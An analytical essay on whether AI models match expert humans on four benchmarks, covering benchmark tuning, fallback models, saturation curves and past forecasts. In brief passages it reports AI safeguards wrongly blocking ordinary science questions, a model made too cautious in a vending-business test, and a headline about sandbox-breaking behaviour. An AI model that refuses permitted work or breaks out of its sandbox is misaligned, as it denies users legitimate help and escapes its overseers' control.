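The GPT-6.2 column may combine scores from two models. ARC Prize gives a single set of scores for "GPT-6.2 (Astra · Sol)", and if it shows the better score on each benchmark, some of the scores could be Sol's. One row can also mix effort settings. Claude Opus 5's row combines 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at Max effort with 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 at High. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers had time for only one setting on the ARC-AGI-3 games. At High, Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

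The most serious gap is the lack of SWE-bench scores, without which nobody can show that any of these three models matches experts on all four benchmarks. This doesn't mean the models would fail, since developers have largely moved on to other tests. Google DeepMind lists 17 tests for Gemini 4 Carbon, and none of the four is among them. Its table for an earlier model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, included three of them: 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt.

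An older model's score is an imperfect substitute for the missing one. According to R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro in June. The Decoder reported 80.3% on Pro for Fable 5, but R&D World's table lists that score for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model and looser safeguards. Fable 5.2 would probably do at least about as well as Fable 5, but newer models sometimes score lower than their predecessors. On ProgramBench, Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, two points below Fable 5.1.

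### The records compared with one model

Fable 5 has known scores on three of the four benchmarks, which makes it a better test of the one-model reading than its successors.

| Benchmark | Best score by any system | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 96 to 97%, August 2026 | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 80.3%, Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5%, ten models | 98.5% |
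| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 | 89.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, GPT-6.2, harness not stated | About 20%, not on the official list |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 53.3%, with a fallback model |

One model came close to the records on software and the ARC puzzles. It beat the average human tester on both puzzle sets, and its SWE-bench Verified score was above the 83.6% inferred for a skilled engineer from outside the project. On the games, it scored well below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for an average tester. Fable 5.2 has since passed that estimate on both harnesses.

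Fable 5.2 has probably met the most lenient version of the forecast, assuming it kept its predecessor's skill at SWE-bench. That version compares a model with the average tester on ARC-AGI and with any single person on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5.2 does not meet a stricter version that uses the human panel's score on ARC-AGI-2, which is 100%.

Most of this inference would be unnecessary if a developer ran one model at one setting on all four benchmarks. That would cost the developer little. A run of Humanity's Last Exam with Fable 5 cost about $2,200, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI games at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

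### Kinds of tuning

Even if one model had scores on all four benchmarks, the phrase "without task-specific tuning" would still be open to interpretation, because developers can adapt a system to a benchmark in ways that range from obvious to nearly undetectable.

| Kind of tuning | Does the forecast's wording exclude it? | Can an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A system built for one benchmark | Yes | Usually, from its builders' description |
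| Training on the benchmark's public training set | Yes | Rarely, unless the developer admits it |
| A custom harness | Yes if it is made for the benchmark, no if it is a general product feature | Yes, if the tester publishes the set-up |
| Reinforcement learning on similar tasks | Yes if the tasks imitate the benchmark, otherwise unclear | Hardly; new tasks of the same kind can give hints |
| Choice of effort and number of attempts | No, if the same choice applies throughout | Yes, if the tester reports every run |
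| A second model that answers blocked requests | No, but the score then belongs to two models | Yes for the tester, but not from the score |

Poetiq's ARC-AGI solver was built for one benchmark. It directs a commercial model to write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, corrects it and combines several independent runs. ARC Prize put the best refinement system of this kind at 54% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, against 37.6% for the best commercial model. When an observer objected that the method might not carry over to real work, Poetiq answered that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was general, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. That may be true, but the ARC score measures only the solver, so it doesn't show how well the larger system does on other tasks.

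Special tools count as problem-solving rather than tuning if the model builds them itself during the test. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code while it played. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions. These programs still make the comparison with people unfair, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

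The o3 model that broke the ARC-AGI-1 record had trained on the contest's public puzzles, which the organisers publish for that purpose. This still counts as training for one benchmark. But the puzzles have been online since 2019, so almost any model trained on web text may have seen some. A sensible test is whether the developer deliberately trained on them, though outsiders can't tell that from the model's answers.

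The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet of ARC Prize rules out harnesses that were made to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that the developer didn't create for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

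By that standard, the Provider Adapter is not task-specific tuning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* adds that commercial developers routinely fit harnesses to each model's quirks. This can raise coding scores. In Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro table, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a common harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's own Codex software. A customer would normally get performance closer to the second figure.

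Even a neutral harness reflects its designers' choices. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a change in the standard prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes from one move to the next. The change gives no hints about any game, but it could raise the score of a model that had failed to take notes.

Choosing the reasoning effort is legitimate, since any user can do it, but picking the best setting for each benchmark after seeing the results inflates scores slightly. GPT-6 Astra's six adapter runs on ARC-AGI-3 averaged 98.3%, and the best scored the well-known 99.9%. A fixed procedure avoids this inflation. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Fable 5 at maximum effort and averaged five trials for most of its coding scores. It also notes that Anthropic copied its rivals' scores from their own reports without rerunning the tests.

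Extra attempts can matter much more. A model that solves a task 80% of the time would succeed 96% of the time with two independent tries, if either success counts. ARC-AGI's rules allow two tries, for people as well as models. On SWE-bench, a score based on two tries would not be comparable with the usual single-attempt results.

### When a second model answers

Anthropic's safeguards let Opus 4.8 answer some of Fable 5's questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a problem the forecast's wording doesn't address. Fable 5.2 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

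This happens far more often on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Anthropic said that it affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Artificial Analysis found that it affected about 8% of the tasks in its index, and Digital Applied, citing Anthropic, reports 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a figure of about 35% for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments. The safeguards had mistaken science questions for dangerous biology or cybersecurity requests.

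On Agents' Last Exam, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry, not in the model's response, so a tester who saved only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators therefore compared models once on the tasks that Fable 5 had done alone and once on all tasks.

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer blocks, is one way to measure the effect of fallback. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95.0%, a difference of two or three tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. If fallback explains that whole gap, Opus 4.8 scored about 18 points lower on the diverted trials than Mythos 5 would have. Unlike the other kinds of tuning, fallback therefore lowers a strong model's score, though it hardly matters on SWE-bench.

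In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. IBTimes UK reports that it fell back to Opus 5 on nine of the 122 tasks (7%) in Agents' Last Exam. The effect of fallback on the 74.2% score for Humanity's Last Exam is unknown but limited. Biology and medicine make up 11% of that exam, so Opus 5 could have contributed at most about 11 points, even if Fable 5.2 had blocked every question in those subjects.

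### Witness: a private test of puzzle games

The hardest kind of tuning to detect is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer could build hundreds of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 without seeing the hidden ones. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the games' format became public, and it hasn't explained the model's jump in score on the benchmark. Annotators could have marked useful moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar games, and training could then have rewarded exploring and discovering rules. The Decoder calls this plausible and stresses that it wouldn't mean Anthropic had trained on the actual tasks.

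One way to check is to give the model unseen games of the same kind. Witness is Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5% to 30.2%.

Opus 5's results on two of the games suggest why. In one, built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results fitted a model trained on data from the genre, though he couldn't tell what data Anthropic had used.

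Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, disagreed with the inference. He argued that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that a bad result on one unusual game may be isolated. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Since Opus 5 had improved across Witness, Kamradt wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks before judging how broad the gain was. Ning later clarified that the improvement on Witness was broader, but still far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

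Kamradt is right that two games prove very little. The difference in overall gains is better evidence, but the scoring rules could account for part of it. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions. If a model goes from using three times as many actions as the human baseline to one and a half times as many, its score rises from 11% to 44%, even though it completes the same levels. A test that counts only completed levels would show no gain.

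The tie with Kimi K3 is harder to explain by scoring rules. Opus 5 and Fable 5 score about 30 points higher than Kimi K3 on ARC-AGI-2, but the three are level on Witness. This is probably partly because Witness has too few games to tell them apart, and partly because some of the Claude models' lead on ARC-AGI depends on the type of task. The Witness results make it more likely that targeted training partly explains Opus 5's jump, but they aren't evidence about the later models that approach 100%.

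### Looking for the same pattern in code and exams

An equivalent test for coding would compare the gain from one model to its successor on SWE-bench with the gain on a private set of similar repairs. SWE-bench Pro includes private code from start-ups that could serve this purpose, and models scored lower on it than on the public tasks in 2025. Repeating that comparison with the models that now score around 80% on the public tasks would show whether the private scores rose as much.

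FrontierCode offers a rougher comparison. When Cognition made the test harder, some models lost far more points than others. Google DeepMind's table also shows that a close result on one coding test may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score 62.3% and 65.5% on FrontierSWE 2, but 3.6% and 9.5% on SWE-sweep, where no model in the table reaches 10%. Neither comparison can separate the effects of tuning from ordinary differences in what the tests require.

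For academic questions, the drop in scores from MMLU to the harder MMLU-CF has the same weakness. The private questions in Humanity's Last Exam would make a better test. Until a comparison using them is published for current models, other science tests offer an indirect check.

If Fable 5.2 had only memorised the exam's published answers, it should have improved little elsewhere. Its reported score with tools is 9 points above Fable 5.1's, and Mowshowitz lists gains over Opus 5.5 of 8 points on STEM professor bench and 16 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. However, its PhysicianBench score fell from 68% to 64%, which Anthropic attributed to noise.

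### Whether broad training counts as tuning

A defender of the forecast can accept everything that Witness suggests and still claim success. They could argue that a model becomes general by training on many kinds of task, so it makes no sense to discount the ones that resemble a benchmark. Similarly, a doctor who worked through hundreds of practice papers before a licensing test has still learned medicine.

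Ning's account of coding supports this reply. Developers first saturated HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, then moved on to regularly renewed competitions, and now build agents that work on whole projects. He expects abstract reasoning to develop the same way. Most of the training effort would go to ARC-AGI-3 first, and wider ability would follow as researchers add unusual cases. If he is right, the narrow gain that Witness detected was an early stage of a broader one.

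Chollet's definition of intelligence leads to the opposite answer because it counts heavy practice against a model, but the forecast is about matching scores. The forecast's condition rules out preparation for one benchmark and allows broad preparation, however expensive. The condition is hard to apply when a developer writes training games because ARC-AGI-3 exists and the model also gets better at other games.

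Skills that nobody trained for would be the best evidence of breadth. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controls physical robots better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, and that it beat most systems built specifically for robots on the RoboDojo benchmark. These are Anthropic's own claims about its product. The model did worse at running a simulated vending business for Andon Labs, a testing company. It paid 40% more for its stock, struggled with memory and treated failing suppliers as possible traps. Fable 5.2 had read the paper about the test, which seems to have made it too cautious to do well.

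## How saturation is forecast, and how past forecasts fared

Humanity's Last Exam has the most room for improvement of the four benchmarks. In September 2026 the best score on its text-only questions was still 9 to 24 points below the estimated ceiling, so any date for its saturation is a forecast. Some forecasters fit a curve to past scores. Others extrapolate a measure of general capability and convert it into benchmark scores. A third method is to survey people and take the median answer.

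### Fitting an S-curve

Scores can't rise in a straight line forever, because they would pass 100%. They usually rise slowly while models solve almost nothing, speed up in the middle and slow down again near the top. The standard choice is therefore a logistic curve, which has this S shape:

$$s(t) = \frac{C}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $s(t)$ is the best score at time $t$, $C$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the date when the score is half the ceiling, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives

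$$\ln\frac{s}{C-s} = k\,(t-t_0)$$

The left side rises in a straight line over time. Once a forecaster has chosen $C$, two dated scores determine the curve.

OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, scored 61.4%. With a ceiling of 100%, $s/(C-s)$ is the odds of a right answer. The odds rose from 0.155 to 1.59, about tenfold in just under 20 months, so they doubled roughly every six months. A score of 90% means odds of 9, or 5.7 times Opus 5.5's. At the same pace, the curve would take another 14.6 months to reach 90%, in December 2027.

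The audits of the exam's answers make a ceiling of 100% unrealistic. With a ceiling of 85%, the curve reaches about 81% by December 2027 and never reaches 90%. The table shows the same calculation for the range of ceilings that the audits suggest.

| Ceiling | Projected score on 31 December 2027 | Month when the score reaches 95% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | June 2028 |
| 85% | 81% | December 2027 |
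| 78% | 76% | August 2027 |
| 70% | 69% | March 2027 |

The more wrong answers an exam's official key contains, the sooner the exam saturates, because models' scores stop rising at a lower level. Those errors also put a score of 90% out of reach, so a forecaster has to specify whether the question is about a particular score or about saturation.

No newer comparable score exists. The 74.2% reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November was with tools, and HLE-Diamond is a different selection of questions. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5, may never publish a newer score on the original exam, because its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists that exam as a legacy evaluation and uses HLE-Diamond in its index.

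### How little two scores can support

A logistic curve can always be fitted perfectly to two scores, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. A straight line also fits them perfectly, and it reaches 90% in September 2027 and 100% in January 2028.

Scores from between the two dates offer a rough check. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve passes through 32% in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Alibaba's audit later measured that model at 40.4% on the text-only questions, so progress was apparently faster than the curve before that date and slower after it. A curve drawn only through Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 5.5 doesn't reach 90% until June 2028, half a year later than the first curve. Some of the apparent slowdown could come from differences in how the two models were tested.

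Random error in the scores matters less. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses one answer to each of 2,158 text-only questions, so a score near 61% has a standard error of about one point. Repeat tests can differ by more. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 53.3% for Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, and in August the leaderboard listed the same arrangement at 55.5%. An error of 2.2 points in Opus 5.5's score would move the forecast date for reaching 90% by only about six weeks.

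A reasonable central guess is that the exam will near its ceiling around the end of 2027, but these two scores don't rule out early 2027 or mid-2028.

### Forecasting in two steps

Fitting a curve to a single benchmark leaves out the same models' results on other benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared this one-step approach with a method that first predicts a model's general capability and then its score.

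They tried two measures of general capability. One, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best accounts for the differences between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. As in chess, a model gains points by beating highly rated opponents. Elo ratings have no ceiling, whereas PC-1 saturates once all its benchmarks do.

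With $x$ for the release date and $z$ for the capability measure, the two steps are

$$z = cx + d, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ez+f)}}$$

where $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ are constants fitted to the data (this $e$ in front of $z$ is not the base of the exponential). The first equation uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. The second uses all the models, on the assumption that a given level of capability produces about the same score in a weak model's generation as in a strong one's. It also assumes a ceiling of 100%.

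To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, fitted each method to the older models and predicted the newer ones. The typical errors on frontier models were:

| Starting from | Directly to the score | Through PC-1 | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 8.2 points | 9.5 points |
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 10.5 points | 19.7 points |

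The extra step of going through Elo improved forecasts based on release date but made those based on the amount of computing used in training much worse. The evidence is limited because few models are ever at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. A method that works over such a short period may not predict scores two years ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because almost every leading model has a release date and an Elo rating. In early 2025 they used this method to forecast three benchmarks for January 2026. Their "low-elicitation" forecast used results from a simple harness, and their "high-elicitation" forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

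The two forecasts of the best SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 were 54% and 87%, and the best actual score was 80.9%. The high-elicitation forecast also put the date when models would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, so models must have passed 90% in the first half of that year, within a few months of the forecast date.

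The method did worse on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches the human experts' baseline. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and expected models to match the experts around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. According to Epoch AI, the best score was already 1.13 at the end of 2025. That date is inside the interval, but this is weak evidence for the method because the interval spans nearly eight years.

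The paper had warned of this error. Nearly all its data came from models that improved mainly through larger training runs, so a trend fitted to them could not include the effect of reasoning longer before answering, a method OpenAI's o1 had just introduced.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict what AI systems would score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most of the 421 participants came through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually no more than five years, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group was therefore far from a representative sample of experts, and it leaned towards expecting fast progress.

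| Benchmark | Best score at the time, including o3 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | — | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | — | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73, simple harness | 1.13 |

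Epoch AI calls the median forecasts mostly good, except on Cybench. They look less accurate when judged by expected and actual gains. The median forecaster expected the SWE-bench Verified score to rise by 16 points, but it rose by 9. On Cybench, the forecaster expected a rise of 27 points, and the score rose by 47. On the logarithmic scale used above for the S-curve, the median forecast was twice the actual progress on SWE-bench Verified and half the actual progress on Cybench.

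The SWE-bench forecast was right about the score but too early, since models passed 88% within the next six months. Epoch AI was puzzled that the best score had stopped near 80%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the reason, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in its own runs. OpenAI's audit later found serious faults in 16.4% of the tasks, but models scored above 90% in 2026, so they must have passed many of the faulty tasks somehow.

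Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and about 81% across all five benchmarks, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. But the 684 ranges concern only five outcomes, so they are weaker evidence of good calibration than 684 separate outcomes would give. One surprising model could have made most of the ranges wrong at once.

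Forecasts of AI's effects were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the result.

Survey participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the others did, but were about as accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmarks to saturate quickly and still think human-level machines are decades away, if they consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress toward such machines.

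### The exam makers' own forecast

The original Humanity's Last Exam paper, from January 2025, said it was plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year. At the time, the best models scored less than 14%.

In the exam makers' own tests, on the full set of questions without tools, no model came close to that. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists GPT-5 as the best of its 2025 models, at 25.3%. Companies reported much higher scores under their own conditions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online list of mostly self-reported results, shows Grok 4 Heavy at 44.4% in July 2025, and OpenAI reported 45.5% with tools for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December. Among the list's leading entries, only Kimi K2.6 scored above 50%, with 54.0% in April 2026.

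On the text-only questions, the S-curve with a ceiling of 100% passes 50% in May 2026, about five months after the makers' date. That is a small miss for a forecast of such a large rise, although the makers called it only plausible, which is a very weak claim. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 kept the observation that models often go from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time, but dropped the date.

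### Errors that recur

The most common mistake in these forecasts is to rely too much on the latest jump. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within about a month of the benchmark's release. Epoch AI's reviewer says this jump led him to expect well over 50% by the end of 2025 and to consider 75% reasonable, but the result was 40.7%. He had also assumed that models would solve nearly all the graduate-level problems before the research-level ones, but the official difficulty levels didn't match how hard the problems were for models.

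Some forecasters also overlook the maximum possible score. A few of the survey's forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on its seven problems. Pimpale and colleagues did include a limit for RE-Bench, but set it lower, at 1.67. Their 100% limit for SWE-bench Verified probably had little effect on a forecast of 87%, but it would matter more for a forecast of 95%.

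Another error is to compare a starting score with a final score that was measured differently. The starting FrontierMath score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own evaluation, while Epoch AI's evaluation of o3 found at most 18.7%. Since Epoch AI also measured the final score, the real gain in 2025 was larger than the table suggests. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. According to Zoom, many published lists for Humanity's Last Exam mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only questions.

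Forecasters also have to guess which scores companies will publish. Many participants expected developers to withhold high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but developers published them. For MMLU and SWE-bench, however, companies stopped reporting scores that a forecaster would need.

Panels have guessed too low more often than too high. The survey's median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, but OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI mentions a separate study from the same year in which biology experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, greatly underestimated how much AI could help with biological work. Todd's review of eighteen months of forecasts found the same tendency. But the forecasts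 for SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam were too high, so making every predicted date earlier would not have corrected all the errors.

### Putting people and models on one scale

These methods can forecast human parity only if the benchmark has a human score. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to get around this by placing groups of people on the same scale as models, which produced the "Top Performer" forecast mentioned earlier.

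The scale comes from the "Rosetta Stone" framework, developed by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $\delta_b$, and predicts the score from the distance between them:

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(\theta_m-\delta_b)}}$$

The constant $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because all benchmarks share one scale, the method can compare models that have no benchmark in common, and it can keep measuring models after any one benchmark has saturated.

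The Epoch Capabilities Index is closely related to this framework. On it, Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 (interval 147.3 to 156.3) and Claude Opus 4.7, released eight months later, at 156.3 (interval 153.5 to 163.9). Each interval is wider than the 6.3-point gap between the models. The two scores probably share some error, so the gap is known more precisely than the intervals imply, but much of the uncertainty remains in any forecast based on the index.

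The policy lab treated each group of people as if it were another model, using human scores from published studies. This produced the following positions:

| Group or model | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5, the strongest model in the data | 2.81 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 |
| Top Performer | 4.53 |

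The lab then drew a straight line through the three best models at each date and extended it. The line reaches 4.53 in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That requires a gain of about 0.8 a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

The position of the top tier is the weakest part of the forecast. It depends on two scores of 90%. The best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken, got one of them. A student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad got the other on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The student's score covered problems of all levels, but the lab entered it as a score on the hardest level, which makes the tier look stronger than it should. Models have already scored above 90% on these problems, with a best score of 99.2% on Math-500, a sample from the same collection.

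If the tier's true position were 0.4 lower or higher, the date would be six months earlier or later. The published interval spans only ten months, so it probably leaves out most of this uncertainty. The lab concedes that most of its human groups have only two to four scores.

Two of the lower tiers are also flawed, because they rely partly on the original testers of GPQA Diamond, whose answers decided which questions went into it. This selection exaggerates the gap between the specialists, who scored 81.2%, and the outsiders, who scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

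A more basic objection is that different things are hard for people and for machines. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space, but a model that solves the chemistry problem may get the common-sense question wrong. A single scale would have to place such a model both above and below an ordinary person.

This problem arose when the lab included all 38 of its benchmarks, and the Average Human ranked above the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for models, so their high scores produced high ability estimates. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests and scored lower. When the lab filled in the missing scores with estimates, most of the expert groups returned to the top of the ranking, but the Average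 Human still ranked too high.

For its main result, the lab removed the eight benchmarks where difficulty for humans and machines differs most. This restores a sensible order, but only by leaving out tasks that contradict the assumption of a single scale. The lab said it was working on a version with several scales for different kinds of ability.

Newer models still have this uneven profile, though the gaps are smaller. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently on closely related versions of a task, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of the wrong answers involved images.

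The excluded tests include ARC-AGI-1, and neither SWE-bench nor Humanity's Last Exam supplied a human score. Of the forecast's four benchmarks, only MMLU contributed to the expert tier, with its paper's estimate of 89.8%. The October 2027 date therefore applies to a certain kind of technical exam and gives very little evidence of when models will match experts at repairing software or solving unfamiliar puzzles.

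## What a saturated score shows about expert ability

People who pass the bar exam can usually do more than the exam tests. It doesn't test how they deal with nervous clients, for example, but the understanding needed to pass it is also useful in the job. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that this link between test and job holds for people but not for AI systems. A language model that passes has shown that it can write correct-looking answers to legal questions, but whether it could advise a client remains unknown.

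A machine's score on legal questions measures more than test performance, contrary to the article's claim, because answering such questions is part of a lawyer's work. But the article is right that the rest of the job needs separate evidence. A saturated benchmark is good evidence of expert ability only if its tasks resemble the expert's work, the system succeeds reliably, and machines and people need similar skills to score highly.

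### What the questions leave out

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) says that high accuracy on the exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions about cutting-edge science. It would "not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence.

A closed-ended question has one answer that a grader can check. Researchers rarely get such questions. They have to choose a problem, decide which experiment is worth the money and notice when a result looks wrong. The exam's question writers did all of that before the model saw the question. Even the makers' narrower claim depends on the official answers being correct, and the audits found many wrong ones.

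*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why AI systems do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Test writers often choose tasks that separate new models from old ones, without comparing either with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models for the test, as schools prepare students for college entrance exams.

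Epoch AI tested AI models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models in November. None met the standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. These results come from one small research organisation, and meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean doing 65% of the job, because a chart with two-thirds of its features right could save a designer an afternoon or be useless.

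The third condition, similar skills, is the hardest to check. One way is to reword a question without changing its meaning, which should make little difference to someone who understands the subject. Reddy M and Karmakar found that rewording MMLU questions lowered six models' accuracy by 7 points on average, and by about 20 points in law, though the study's accuracy figures are doubtful. Google DeepMind has since run a better test of how well success carries over between similar tasks.

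### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from tasks that most people can do without special knowledge. One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Others require simple arithmetic, everyday physics or following a formatting rule.

The 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related prompts. Each family started from a "seed" prompt that at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to judge the seed prompt simple and relatable, and find it shocking that a leading model would fail it.

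The study reports three kinds of score for 18 models. The usual one is single-attempt accuracy. The other two are based on repeated runs over all the variants in a family. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can succeed at least once, and family pass^4 measures whether it succeeds consistently. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

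An example shows how a high single-attempt score turns into a lower consistency score. Suppose that a model answers 97% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and that it must answer all four prompts in a family correctly in four separate runs. That makes 16 answers. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 16 right is

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

So the model would be fully consistent on only 61% of families. If it instead failed the same few families every time and made no other mistakes, it would be fully consistent on 97%.

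| How the mistakes fall | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 61% |
| Average of the five best models | 85.8% |
| All in the same few families | 97% |

The figure of 16 answers is an interpretation, but the results support it. If a model needed only one right answer to each of the four prompts, a model with 96% accuracy would fail at most 4 × 4 = 16% of families and score at least 84%. The least consistent of the five models scored 80.5%, so the measure must require more than one right answer per prompt.

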